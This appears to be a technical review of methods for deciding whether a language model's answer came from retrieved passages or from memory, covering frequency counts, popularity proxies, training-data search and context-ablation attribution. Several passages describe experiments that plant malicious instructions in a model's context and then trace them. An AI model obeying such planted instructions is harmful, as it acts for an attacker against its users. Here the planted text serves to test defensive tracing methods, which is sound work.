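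The outcome is one of five knowledge statuses. Knowledge is consistent if the model favors a single answer, and conflicting if it favors several about equally over the others. Either kind is correct if the favored answers include the true one, and wrong otherwise. Knowledge is absent if the model favors no answer or gives mostly invalid ones.

The shape of the distribution contains information that a single measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, misses. Suppose a model splits its answers to one question 45%, 45% and 10% among three options, and its answers to another 60%, 20% and 20%. Both distributions have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, but the first has two equally common top answers, while the second has one answer three times as common as either of the others.

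Xiao and colleagues applied the tests to nine models on four datasets, first without passages and then with passages that supported the true answer. The share of questions with consistent correct knowledge rose for every model and dataset. It rose most on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and least on a dataset about cancer treatments. But the passages sometimes made results worse. On Natural Questions, for instance, they led the Gemma models to guess at random more often, which the researchers attribute to the length of the passages.

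If the model's knowledge shifts from absent or consistently wrong to consistently correct when it receives a passage, that is good evidence that the passage affected its answers. The method is less informative when the model was already consistently correct. On HotpotQA, nearly 99% of the questions in this group stayed there when Gemma-2-9B received the passages, but that would have happened whether the model read the passages or ignored them. The experiments covered only three-option questions and passages that supported the correct answer, so the shifts may differ in a real retrieval system.

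### An example with 20 answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 20 attempts without passages. Its observed success rate is 35%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%. The model would fail a test that requires a 50% success rate, although a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would get 7 or fewer correct answers about 13% of the time.

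The model might pass under a different rule. If the experimenter had asked only once, it would have had about a 35% chance of passing. If the rule had required at least one correct answer in eight attempts, the chance would have been about 97%. The result also depends on whether refusals are counted. If 10 of the 13 other replies were refusals, the formula used by Calderon and colleagues would give 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7, and the model would pass.

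Getting 7 correct answers out of 20 is stronger evidence that the model remembers the answer when there are many possible answers. Random guessing would almost never produce 7 correct answers to a question about the author of an obscure novel, but it would produce about 7 on average if there were only three options. If the 13 wrong answers are all different names, the correct name is still clearly the model's most common answer, but if they are all the same name, the model gives that wrong name more often than the correct one.

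Suppose the question is about the obscure novel, and the model is correct all 20 times with a passage that names the author. If its true success rate is 35% closed-book and 100% with the passage, it would have been wrong without the passage in 65% of runs and right anyway in the other 35%. We can't tell from these figures which runs those are, or whether the model used its memory in any of them.

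### Correct answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues kept the passages and studied what happens when these contain too little information. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even an untrue one. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency from the question and the passages, and its judgements matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. They then used Gemini to sort questions by whether their context was sufficient, taking 452 from FreshQA and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, another set of questions that require several facts. Four models answered the questions after reasoning step by step, and a language model graded the answers.

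The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the context was insufficient.

| | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 | 10.1 | 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues report that the three larger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. This rate depends heavily on the questions. On the insufficient cases in their small human-labelled set, which they designed to be difficult, GPT-4o was correct 23% of the time and the other models 8% to 10%.

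Memory is one of eight explanations they offer. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a fair chance when a question names only two bands to choose from. It may also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In other cases, it combines the passages with information from its weights. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role from memory. The remaining explanations are unusually complex reasoning and mistakes by the automatic judges. The test cases suggest that about 8% of the contexts Gemini labelled insufficient were sufficient, too few to account for the larger models' results.

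Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of the correct answers, because the models answered many of the questions correctly without passages. They add that models still gave many correct answers after the researchers excluded the questions each model could answer closed-book. The passages may have supplied something that memory lacked, but a closed-book test can miss answers that a model has in memory. Gemini declined every FreshQA question without documents, so the researchers could not have excluded any of its FreshQA questions, including those whose answers it had in memory.

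## Can training frequency or an entity's popularity predict what the model knows?

A closed-book test can miss a fact in the weights because the model declines to answer or the question doesn't elicit it. Two other methods estimate what a model knows without asking it about the fact. One counts the training documents that mention the fact, and the other uses the popularity of the question's subject as a proxy for that count.

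### Counting training documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimates whether a model knows where Dante was born by counting the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. It finds them with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

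In closed-book tests, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA when its training text held about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000. On Natural Questions, human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

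It mattered that the researchers counted documents mentioning both the question's entity and the answer's. Accuracy also rose with counts of the question's entity alone, but that relationship disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about Dante, few of which say where he was born.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether a model knows an answer because it trained on the relevant documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of TriviaQA questions, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. But the deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers examined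 only questions whose documents they had deleted, so the shorter training may explain some of the drop.

The counts are noisy. In a manual check of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some useful information, and the remaining 40% mentioned both entities but contained nothing useful.

### Page views as a substitute

Most companies do not publish their training data, and even published data takes weeks to process. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views instead of training frequency. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, with subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

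Accuracy tended to rise with the popularity of the subject in all ten models tested. The correlation was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3, so popularity left most of the variation in accuracy unexplained even for GPT-3. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

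For some relations, a subject's popularity barely predicted whether models answered correctly. Models named the right country about as often for obscure subjects as for famous ones, probably because a name often hints at a country. When a relation had few possible answers, they also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a color.

Mallen and colleagues used popularity to decide when a system should retrieve documents. They set a page-view threshold for each kind of relation, and the system searched only when the subject fell below it. The best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any system without a threshold. Skipping the search helped because retrieval had turned a correct GPT-3 answer into a wrong one on 10% of questions, usually when the passage did not contain the answer. Such a threshold can raise average accuracy even if it misjudges many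 individual questions.

### What newer models changed

Kandpal and colleagues estimated from BLOOM's results, by extrapolation, that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Results from later models weaken that conclusion, at least for facts in Wikipedia. When Calderon and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the text leading up to a fact, it could supply 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth.

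The gap was much wider when the model had to recall the same facts from separate questions. It passed on 84.6% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised these rates by 11.3 and 20.1 percentage points, respectively. A subject's obscurity is weak evidence that such a model's weights lack a fact, but better evidence that the model will fail to produce it when asked.

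Outside Wikipedia, rare knowledge remains patchy. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for training frequency. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.15 for a topic with 32 works and 0.58 for one with 1.2 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 and 0.90 on those two topics.

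Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance. Models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23, which neither variable can explain. The formula also predicts the average quality of references that the model chose to list, so a user who asks about one particular paper may get a much better or worse result.

Frequency predicts accuracy less well once the model has documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this with nanochat, a small model with open training data. Without a passage, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. With a passage, accuracy rose more slowly with frequency. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy fell as frequency rose when they supplied a paragraph known to contain the answer.

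### Searching the training text

Counting occurrences of an exact phrase is now much faster. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine around a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text from that position onward. For example, the text "aabaca" has six endings, one starting at each letter, which sort as "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The endings that begin with "a" are next to each other, so the engine only has to find the first and last of them to count four occurrences of "a".

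Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding one end of the block in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 41 comparisons. The engine counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. It can also find documents that contain several phrases, such as "Dante" and "Florence". Unlike an entity linker, it can't distinguish the city from a person named Florence.

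*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to check whole responses from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, against their training text. The index for the largest model covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text. From each position in a response, the system finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in that text, and discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The runs it keeps are usually long or contain unusual words. For each one, the system retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how well they match the prompt and response. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

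When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found the phrase in the training data. The researchers warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. Many pages state when the Space Needle was built, so the model would probably have written the same sentence even if the page the system displayed had not been in the training data.

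The training passages that influence a model's answer may not state the fact it gives. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) estimated how much training passages influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. It used gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect a prediction. This method was the best at finding influential passages, but keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. The two sets of passages overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

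A match between an answer and the training data is especially misleading when the model has retrieved documents. If a system retrieves a Wikipedia article that was also in the training data and the model copies a sentence from it, a search of the training data will find that sentence, even though it came from the retrieved copy.

Failing to find a match is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method, because each new name broke the match.

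### Popularity and resistance to a contradicting passage

Popularity might also predict whether a model keeps its own answer when a passage contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by page views. In one condition, the prompt contained a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by the question. In another, the prompt first included the model's own closed-book answer as an earlier turn in the conversation, then gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

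The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| | False sentence only, least popular | False sentence only, most popular | After its own answer, least popular | After its own answer, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
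| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but in the results that figure belongs to the obscure ones.

Popularity clearly mattered for four of the models when they had already committed to an answer. When the models saw only the false sentence, popularity made a large difference only for Llama. A standard retrieval system is closer to this second condition, since the model normally reads the passages before it answers. Instructions had an even larger effect than popularity. The models adopted the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

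Jeripity Venkata separates two properties of a remembered fact. Strength is how often the fact appeared in the training text, and the paper estimates it from page views. Uniqueness is how consistently the training text presents the fact, and the paper estimates it from how rarely people have edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The two measures were uncorrelated. In a regression on all five models together, models were less likely to adopt a false answer about a popular subject (the coefficient for strength was −0.92). The coefficient for edits was +0.02 (p = .893).

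This is weak evidence against uniqueness. The edit count covers the subject's whole entry, so changes to a politician's list of offices would make his father's name look unstable. PopQA also mostly contains facts that do not change, whereas Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found uniqueness to be the better predictor on a dataset with changing and disputed facts.

The −0.92 figure also needs caution. Analyzed separately, the models had coefficients between −0.38 and −0.50, and the paper doesn't explain why the joint figure is about twice as large. A switch from natural to base-10 logarithms would account for it, since −0.92 divided by 2.3 is −0.40. The regressions also didn't control for whether the model had answered correctly to begin with. Closed-book accuracy was only 40% to 62%, so the models may have been more resistant on popular subjects simply because they knew more of the answers.

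### From a group of questions to a single answer

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count the training documents, so researchers use open collections instead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) did this for Llama and Qwen models, whose overlap with the open data is unknown. Open collections are reasonable for comparing groups of questions, because Kandpal and colleagues found that five collections ranked facts by frequency similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, but they can't show whether a particular model trained on a particular fact.

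Even with open data, the count depends on what the researcher treats as a mention. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a corpus mentions an entity under any name separately from how often it uses one exact name. Samuel Clemens could have a high count by the first measure, because of text about Mark Twain, and a low one by the second. The count also depends on which languages are included. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency predicted recall across languages, but Kandpal and colleagues had counted only the English part of BLOOM's multilingual training text, so their counts miss any fact the model learned in French.

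A model can also answer correctly about a fact that was never in its training data. When Calderon and colleagues allowed step-by-step reasoning, models designed for it could answer questions about 5% to 20% of the facts they had failed to complete from context. Some of these answers may have come from inference or educated guesses based on related facts. An event's date is firmer evidence that it was absent from the training data than a count of zero mentions. *LUMOS* (2026) includes questions about events after the release of OLMo 2. The model could guess the answers but could not have learned them in training.

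A model can also lose access to a fact it saw often in training. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked learning over intervals of 20,000 training steps. Models lost about 5% of the facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages during an interval, and learned about 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. Instruction tuning after pretraining can also change what a model recalls or declines to answer, without changing the pretraining counts.

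These estimates are most useful as starting probabilities that a closed-book test can revise. Suppose a model knows 90% of the facts in a well-documented group and 30% of those in an obscure one. Suppose also that the test detects 80% of the facts the model knows and never passes one it doesn't know. If the model fails the test on a fact, the chance that it knows the fact is still 64% in the first group (0.18 / 0.28), but only 8% in the second (0.06 / 0.76). Neither these probabilities nor the test result shows whether the model used its memory of the fact when it answered.

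## What happens to the answer when passages are removed?

Context ablation tests whether a model used the passages in its input. The experimenter removes some or all of them and measures how the answer changes.

The experimenter usually measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer, once with the passages and once without. This detects changes too small to alter the text, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. If the company doesn't provide these, the experimenter can generate new answers without the passages and measure how closely their wording matches the original.

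### From one removal to many

Removing all the passages gives a single figure for the whole context. To find out which passage mattered, the experimenter can remove one at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage sᵢ as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ),

where R, Q and C are again the response, the question and the context. A high score means that the response became much less likely without the passage.

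Scoring n passages with leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model. Five passages take only six runs, but scoring every sentence of a Wikipedia article takes 167 on average in one of the datasets below, where the average article has 166 sentences. Leave-one-out also fails when two passages contain the same fact, because removing one still leaves the fact in the other for the model to read.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random sets of sentences instead. Each removal is recorded as an ablation vector, a list with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence removed. For a context of three sentences, the vector (1, 0, 1) removes only the second. Each sentence has an even chance of being kept, so on average half of the sentences remain.

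For each vector v, the model computes f(v), the probability of the original response given the remaining sentences. ContextCite converts this to log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a sum of separate effects might not. It then fits the equation

log-odds(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where d is the number of sentences. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i raises the log-odds of the response, and serves as its attribution score.

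The fitting procedure is LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The penalty sets small weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low. If k of d sentences matter, the number of random sets required grows roughly with k log d. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 sets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

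The experimenter can use the same runs to score any part of the response. To score a single statement, they use the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the preceding part of the response.

### An example with three sentences

Suppose a model answers "Lind" when asked who designed a bridge, and the context contains three sentences:

1. Ada Lind designed the bridge.
2. Lind had an office beside the river.
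3. The bridge is green.

There are only eight possible sets, so the experimenter can test them all. The figures are invented.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Lind" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −1.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Because each sentence is present in half the sets, ordinary regression without a penalty gives it a weight equal to the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. For sentence 1, that is 1.6 − (−2.4) = 4.0. The weights of sentences 2 and 3 are 1.1 and 0.1. The intercept b is the overall average minus half the sum of the weights, or −0.4 − 2.6 = −3.0.

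In a balanced example like this one, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If the penalty moves them by 0.2, the weights become 3.8, 0.9 and 0, so sentence 3 drops out, as it should. The intercept rises to −2.75, so the penalty also slightly overstates how likely the answer is without any context.

### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to evaluate attribution scores. The first, the top-k log-probability drop, is how much the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed. In the bridge example, removing sentence 1 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.14, so the top-1 drop is ln(0.90 / 0.14), or about 1.86. A method that ranked sentence 3 first would produce a drop close to zero.

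The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The experimenter draws new random sets of sentences and adds up the scores in each set. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities given each set. It is 1 if the sums rank the sets in the same order as the probabilities, as they do with the unpenalized weights in the bridge example.

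Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, and CNN DailyMail asks for summaries of news articles. They compared ContextCite with alternatives that included leave-one-out, the similarity between each sentence and the response, and gradients, which estimate how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in each token. With 32 random sets, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives on both measures, and it improved further with more sets.

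Another alternative used attention weights. Each of the model's many attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the head takes from each one. An ordinary run already produces these weights, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. Averaged over all heads, they performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

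A likely reason is that only some heads carry information relevant to the answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give the example of Phi-3.5-mini reading a report of a football game and naming the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weight on the three field-goal distances, while two others put high weight on apparently unrelated words. The average weight over all heads was highest at a seemingly arbitrary token. This example shows how averaging can hide a useful head, but it doesn't explain why averaging did so much less harm on Llama.

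ContextCite also tests its method on answers with a known cause, by planting instructions in the context that changed the response. The main text reports that the method ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. The appendix supports that figure for Llama-3-8B (about 99% of 91 successful attacks) but gives lower rates for Phi-3-mini, 90% and 85% on two sets of about 20 attacks each. These cases were fairly easy because each response had one dominant cause and the model had no reason to produce it from memory.

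*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the top-k drop and the LDS as measures of how well a method's scores reflect what the context contributed. Neither metric accounts for the weights as a possible source, so a method can do well on both without showing whether the answer also came from the weights.

### The same removal on three scales

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ContextCite can identify statements a model makes from memory, because it should not attribute them to any part of the context. To use this as a rule, the experimenter has to decide how small an effect counts as none. The four invented answers from the first section show how much the verdict depends on that decision. A is the obscure fact, B and C are the two answers about Australia's capital, and D is the answer about the ceremony. Each row compares the answer when the passage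 is present and when it is removed.

| | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 to 0.02) | 0.93 | 3.86 | 6.84 |
| B (0.98 to 0.90) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.69 |
| C (0.93 to 0.90) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| D (0.96 to 0.05) | 0.91 | 2.95 | 6.12 |

A and D show large effects on every scale, and C shows small ones. B's effect looks negligible as a change in probability, but in log-odds it is about a quarter of A's. Removing the passage lowers the odds of "Canberra" from 49:1 to 9:1 and raises the chance of a different answer from 2% to 10%.

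In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. By that standard, the passage is relevant in A and D but not in B. In B, it is relevant with a log-odds threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 2. Under the rule "no attribution, hence memory", whether B counts as memory-derived therefore depends on the choice of threshold, which has nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

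The change in probability is more useful for estimating how often users would see a different answer, because log-odds magnify tiny changes near certainty. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, more than the passage adds in B, but would change the answer in fewer than one run in a thousand. Log-odds are more sensitive for detecting whether the passage had any effect at all, but the experimenter also needs to know how much irrelevant changes move them. The experimenter can estimate this by removing passages that have no bearing on the question, like the one in C. If such removals usually shift the log-odds by about 0.4, B's 1.69 is probably a real effect.

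Scores also depend on the length of the statement, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored a summary sentence about the arrest of a gambling company's director, the top source scored 34.3. When Llama-3-8B answered that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the top score was 0.04, so no single threshold would suit both statements.

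The low score for Askin could mean that the model already knew his party, or that the whole article it was reading about him made his party clear in so many places that no single sentence mattered. Running the model without the article would help to separate these explanations.

A statement can also get a low score because it follows from an earlier part of the response. Suppose a model reads a biography and writes that a man was born in 1990 and is 34 years old. When ContextCite scores the age, the birth year is already in the response, so removing the biography may have little effect, even though the age came from it indirectly. *Tokengeist* (2026), which studies long conversations, addresses this by tracing a statement to earlier statements and then those to their sources. This recursive approach recovered such chains both with ContextCite's scores and with scores based on attention.

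### What the intercept estimates

If every entry of the ablation vector is 0, the weights drop out of ContextCite's equation and only the intercept b remains. The intercept therefore estimates the log-odds of the response without any context. A closed-book test measures the same quantity directly. ContextCite computes the intercept but returns only the weights.

The regression's estimate for the closed-book condition is an extrapolation. The HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences. A random subset of 42 sentences contains about 21, and nearly always between 11 and 31. The chance that it contains none is about one in four trillion. The regression therefore has no closed-book examples to fit, and its estimate relies on the assumption that the effects measured with about half the sentences present stay linear as the rest are removed.

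An experimenter can get the closed-book figure with one extra run, using no passages, and compare it with the intercept. If the two differ greatly, the passages' effects do not add up as the equation assumes, and the equation's weights are less reliable.

### When several passages contain the same fact

Straight-line extrapolation works badly when the context repeats a fact. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −3 with no copies of the fact and 3 with one or more. The probability is then about 0.05 without the fact and 0.95 with any number of copies. The table gives each copy's score under three methods and the closed-book probability implied by the regression's intercept, all computed without LASSO's penalty.

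| Copies | Leave-one-out | Regression weight | Shapley value | Removing all copies | Closed-book probability from the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.87 |

When a passage has two or more copies, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero. Removing random sets works better with two copies, because some sets remove both. But with five copies, only one set in 32 removes them all. The fitted weights become small, and the intercept implies that the model would probably give the answer without any context, when the real probability is only 5%. An answer that depends entirely on the documents would then look as if it came from memory.

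Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking the regression's weights on a few sets it was not fitted to. That may not catch the problem here, since most of those sets will also contain at least one copy. With 32 random sets, there is about a 36% chance that none leaves out all five copies.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with duplicates by sharing out the credit. The experimenter adds the passages to an empty context one at a time in a random order, records how much each addition raises the answer's probability or log-odds, and averages over all orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the value of passage i as

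φᵢ = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R with i) − v(R)].

The sum runs over every set R of the other passages, where |R| is the number of passages in R, n is the total number of passages, and v(R) is the answer's probability or log-odds when the passages in R are the only ones in the context. In the example, whichever copy comes first raises the log-odds by 6 and the rest add nothing. Each of the five copies comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each has a value of 6/5 = 1.2.

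Exact Shapley values require running the model on every possible subset of the passages. Ten passages require 1,024 runs, and 42 sentences would require more than four trillion. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) concludes that exact computation is feasible only for a small number of documents. The paper also warns against assuming that documents are independent, since those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

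Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a regression similar to ContextCite's, but gives the most weight to sets that keep almost everything or almost nothing. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest had a larger effect than removing those that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when the methods used few sets.

Wang and colleagues studied the problem of duplicates by inserting the same malicious instruction into long documents five times. They divided the documents into 100-word passages, and each method had to pick the five passages most responsible for Llama-3.1-8B's answer. The table gives the range across three datasets. Recall is the share of instruction-containing passages that the method picked.

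| Method | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.55–0.63 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 random sets | 0.60–0.70 | 362–648 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.77–0.82 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |

The best methods could not reach a recall of 1 because some instructions ran across two passages, so there were more than five passages to find. Between 94% and 98% of the passages that TracLLM picked contained part of the instruction.

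TracLLM divides the context into a few large groups and scores each one. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until each group contains a single passage. When it estimates Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of the increases for each group. This makes a copy's score less dependent on the number of duplicates. With five copies, the largest 20% come from the orders in which a given copy comes before the other four, so every copy would score 6 instead of 1.2. Such a score shows that a passage could have produced the answer in a favorable arrangement, which is useful for finding malicious text, but it is weaker evidence that the model relied on that particular copy.

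The quickest method in the table puts one passage at a time in the context and measures the probability of the answer. It worked because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the answer on its own. When the answer required two passages together, the method's recall fell to 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. The method is also of little use when the model can produce the answer from its weights, since almost any passage would then appear sufficient.

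When a context contains more relevant passages than TracLLM looks for, Wang and colleagues remove the passages it finds and run it again, repeating this until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 rounds on average and found 80% of the relevant passages. The procedure assumes that the answer will eventually change, but it may not if the model can also recall the answer from its weights.

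Duplicates also occur without an attack. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which presents a method for selecting passages for a model to read, notes that retrieval systems don't always filter out sentences with the same meaning. When the method used leave-one-out scores, duplicated evidence appeared worthless, and the selection became close to random.

Duplicates can also skew which questions end up in a test set. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined an existing method that selects questions about visual documents by masking parts of the page and discarding ambiguous cases. The method kept 78 of 115 questions (68%) whose evidence appeared only once, but 11 of 30 (37%) whose evidence appeared more than once. The second group is small, but a test set built this way would contain too few of the cases on which removal methods fail.

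Duplicate passages matter less than these results may suggest when the question is whether an answer came from the documents or the weights. Removing all the passages has an effect of 6 in the example above, however many copies there are, and measuring it takes only two runs. The more elaborate methods are needed to divide that effect among the passages. None of them solves the similar problem that arises when a fact is both in a passage and in the model's memory.

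### Making removal cheaper

ContextCite with 32 random sets takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can happen in parallel. Several later methods are designed to use less compute.

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out by more than 300 times using three shortcuts. It reuses computation for the text before the removed sentence. It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs whose removal had the largest effects. It can also score a large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. Liu and colleagues found that, on HotpotQA, scores from models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters correlated with those from Llama-3.1-70B at 0.88 and 0.94, respectively.

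The smaller model is a risky substitute for detecting memory. Its weights probably store fewer obscure facts, so removing a passage could greatly lower the probability it assigns to an answer that the large model would still produce from its own weights. A high correlation across HotpotQA sentences doesn't rule this out, because most of those sentences are irrelevant to the question under either model.

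The effect of removing a paragraph also closely matched the sum of the leave-one-out scores of its sentences, with a correlation of 0.97. If a paragraph stated the same fact twice, the sum would be near zero but the effect of removing the paragraph would be large. The high correlation suggests that such repetition was uncommon in HotpotQA. Removing one paragraph at a time does not solve the problem when the copies are in different paragraphs, because the model can still read the fact in another paragraph.

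AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses attention weights but learns how much to rely on each head. It runs the model with 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, about 64,000 runs in total, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the removals' effects. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run of the model. Including training, AT2 takes less computation than 32 runs per response once there are more than about 2,000 responses to score. It performed about as well as regressions fitted separately to each response with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average of attention weights did poorly.

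It may be possible to use even fewer runs, with a firmer guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once, assuming the model's behavior is stable in a particular sense. Even exact leave-one-out scores would miss duplicate passages, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

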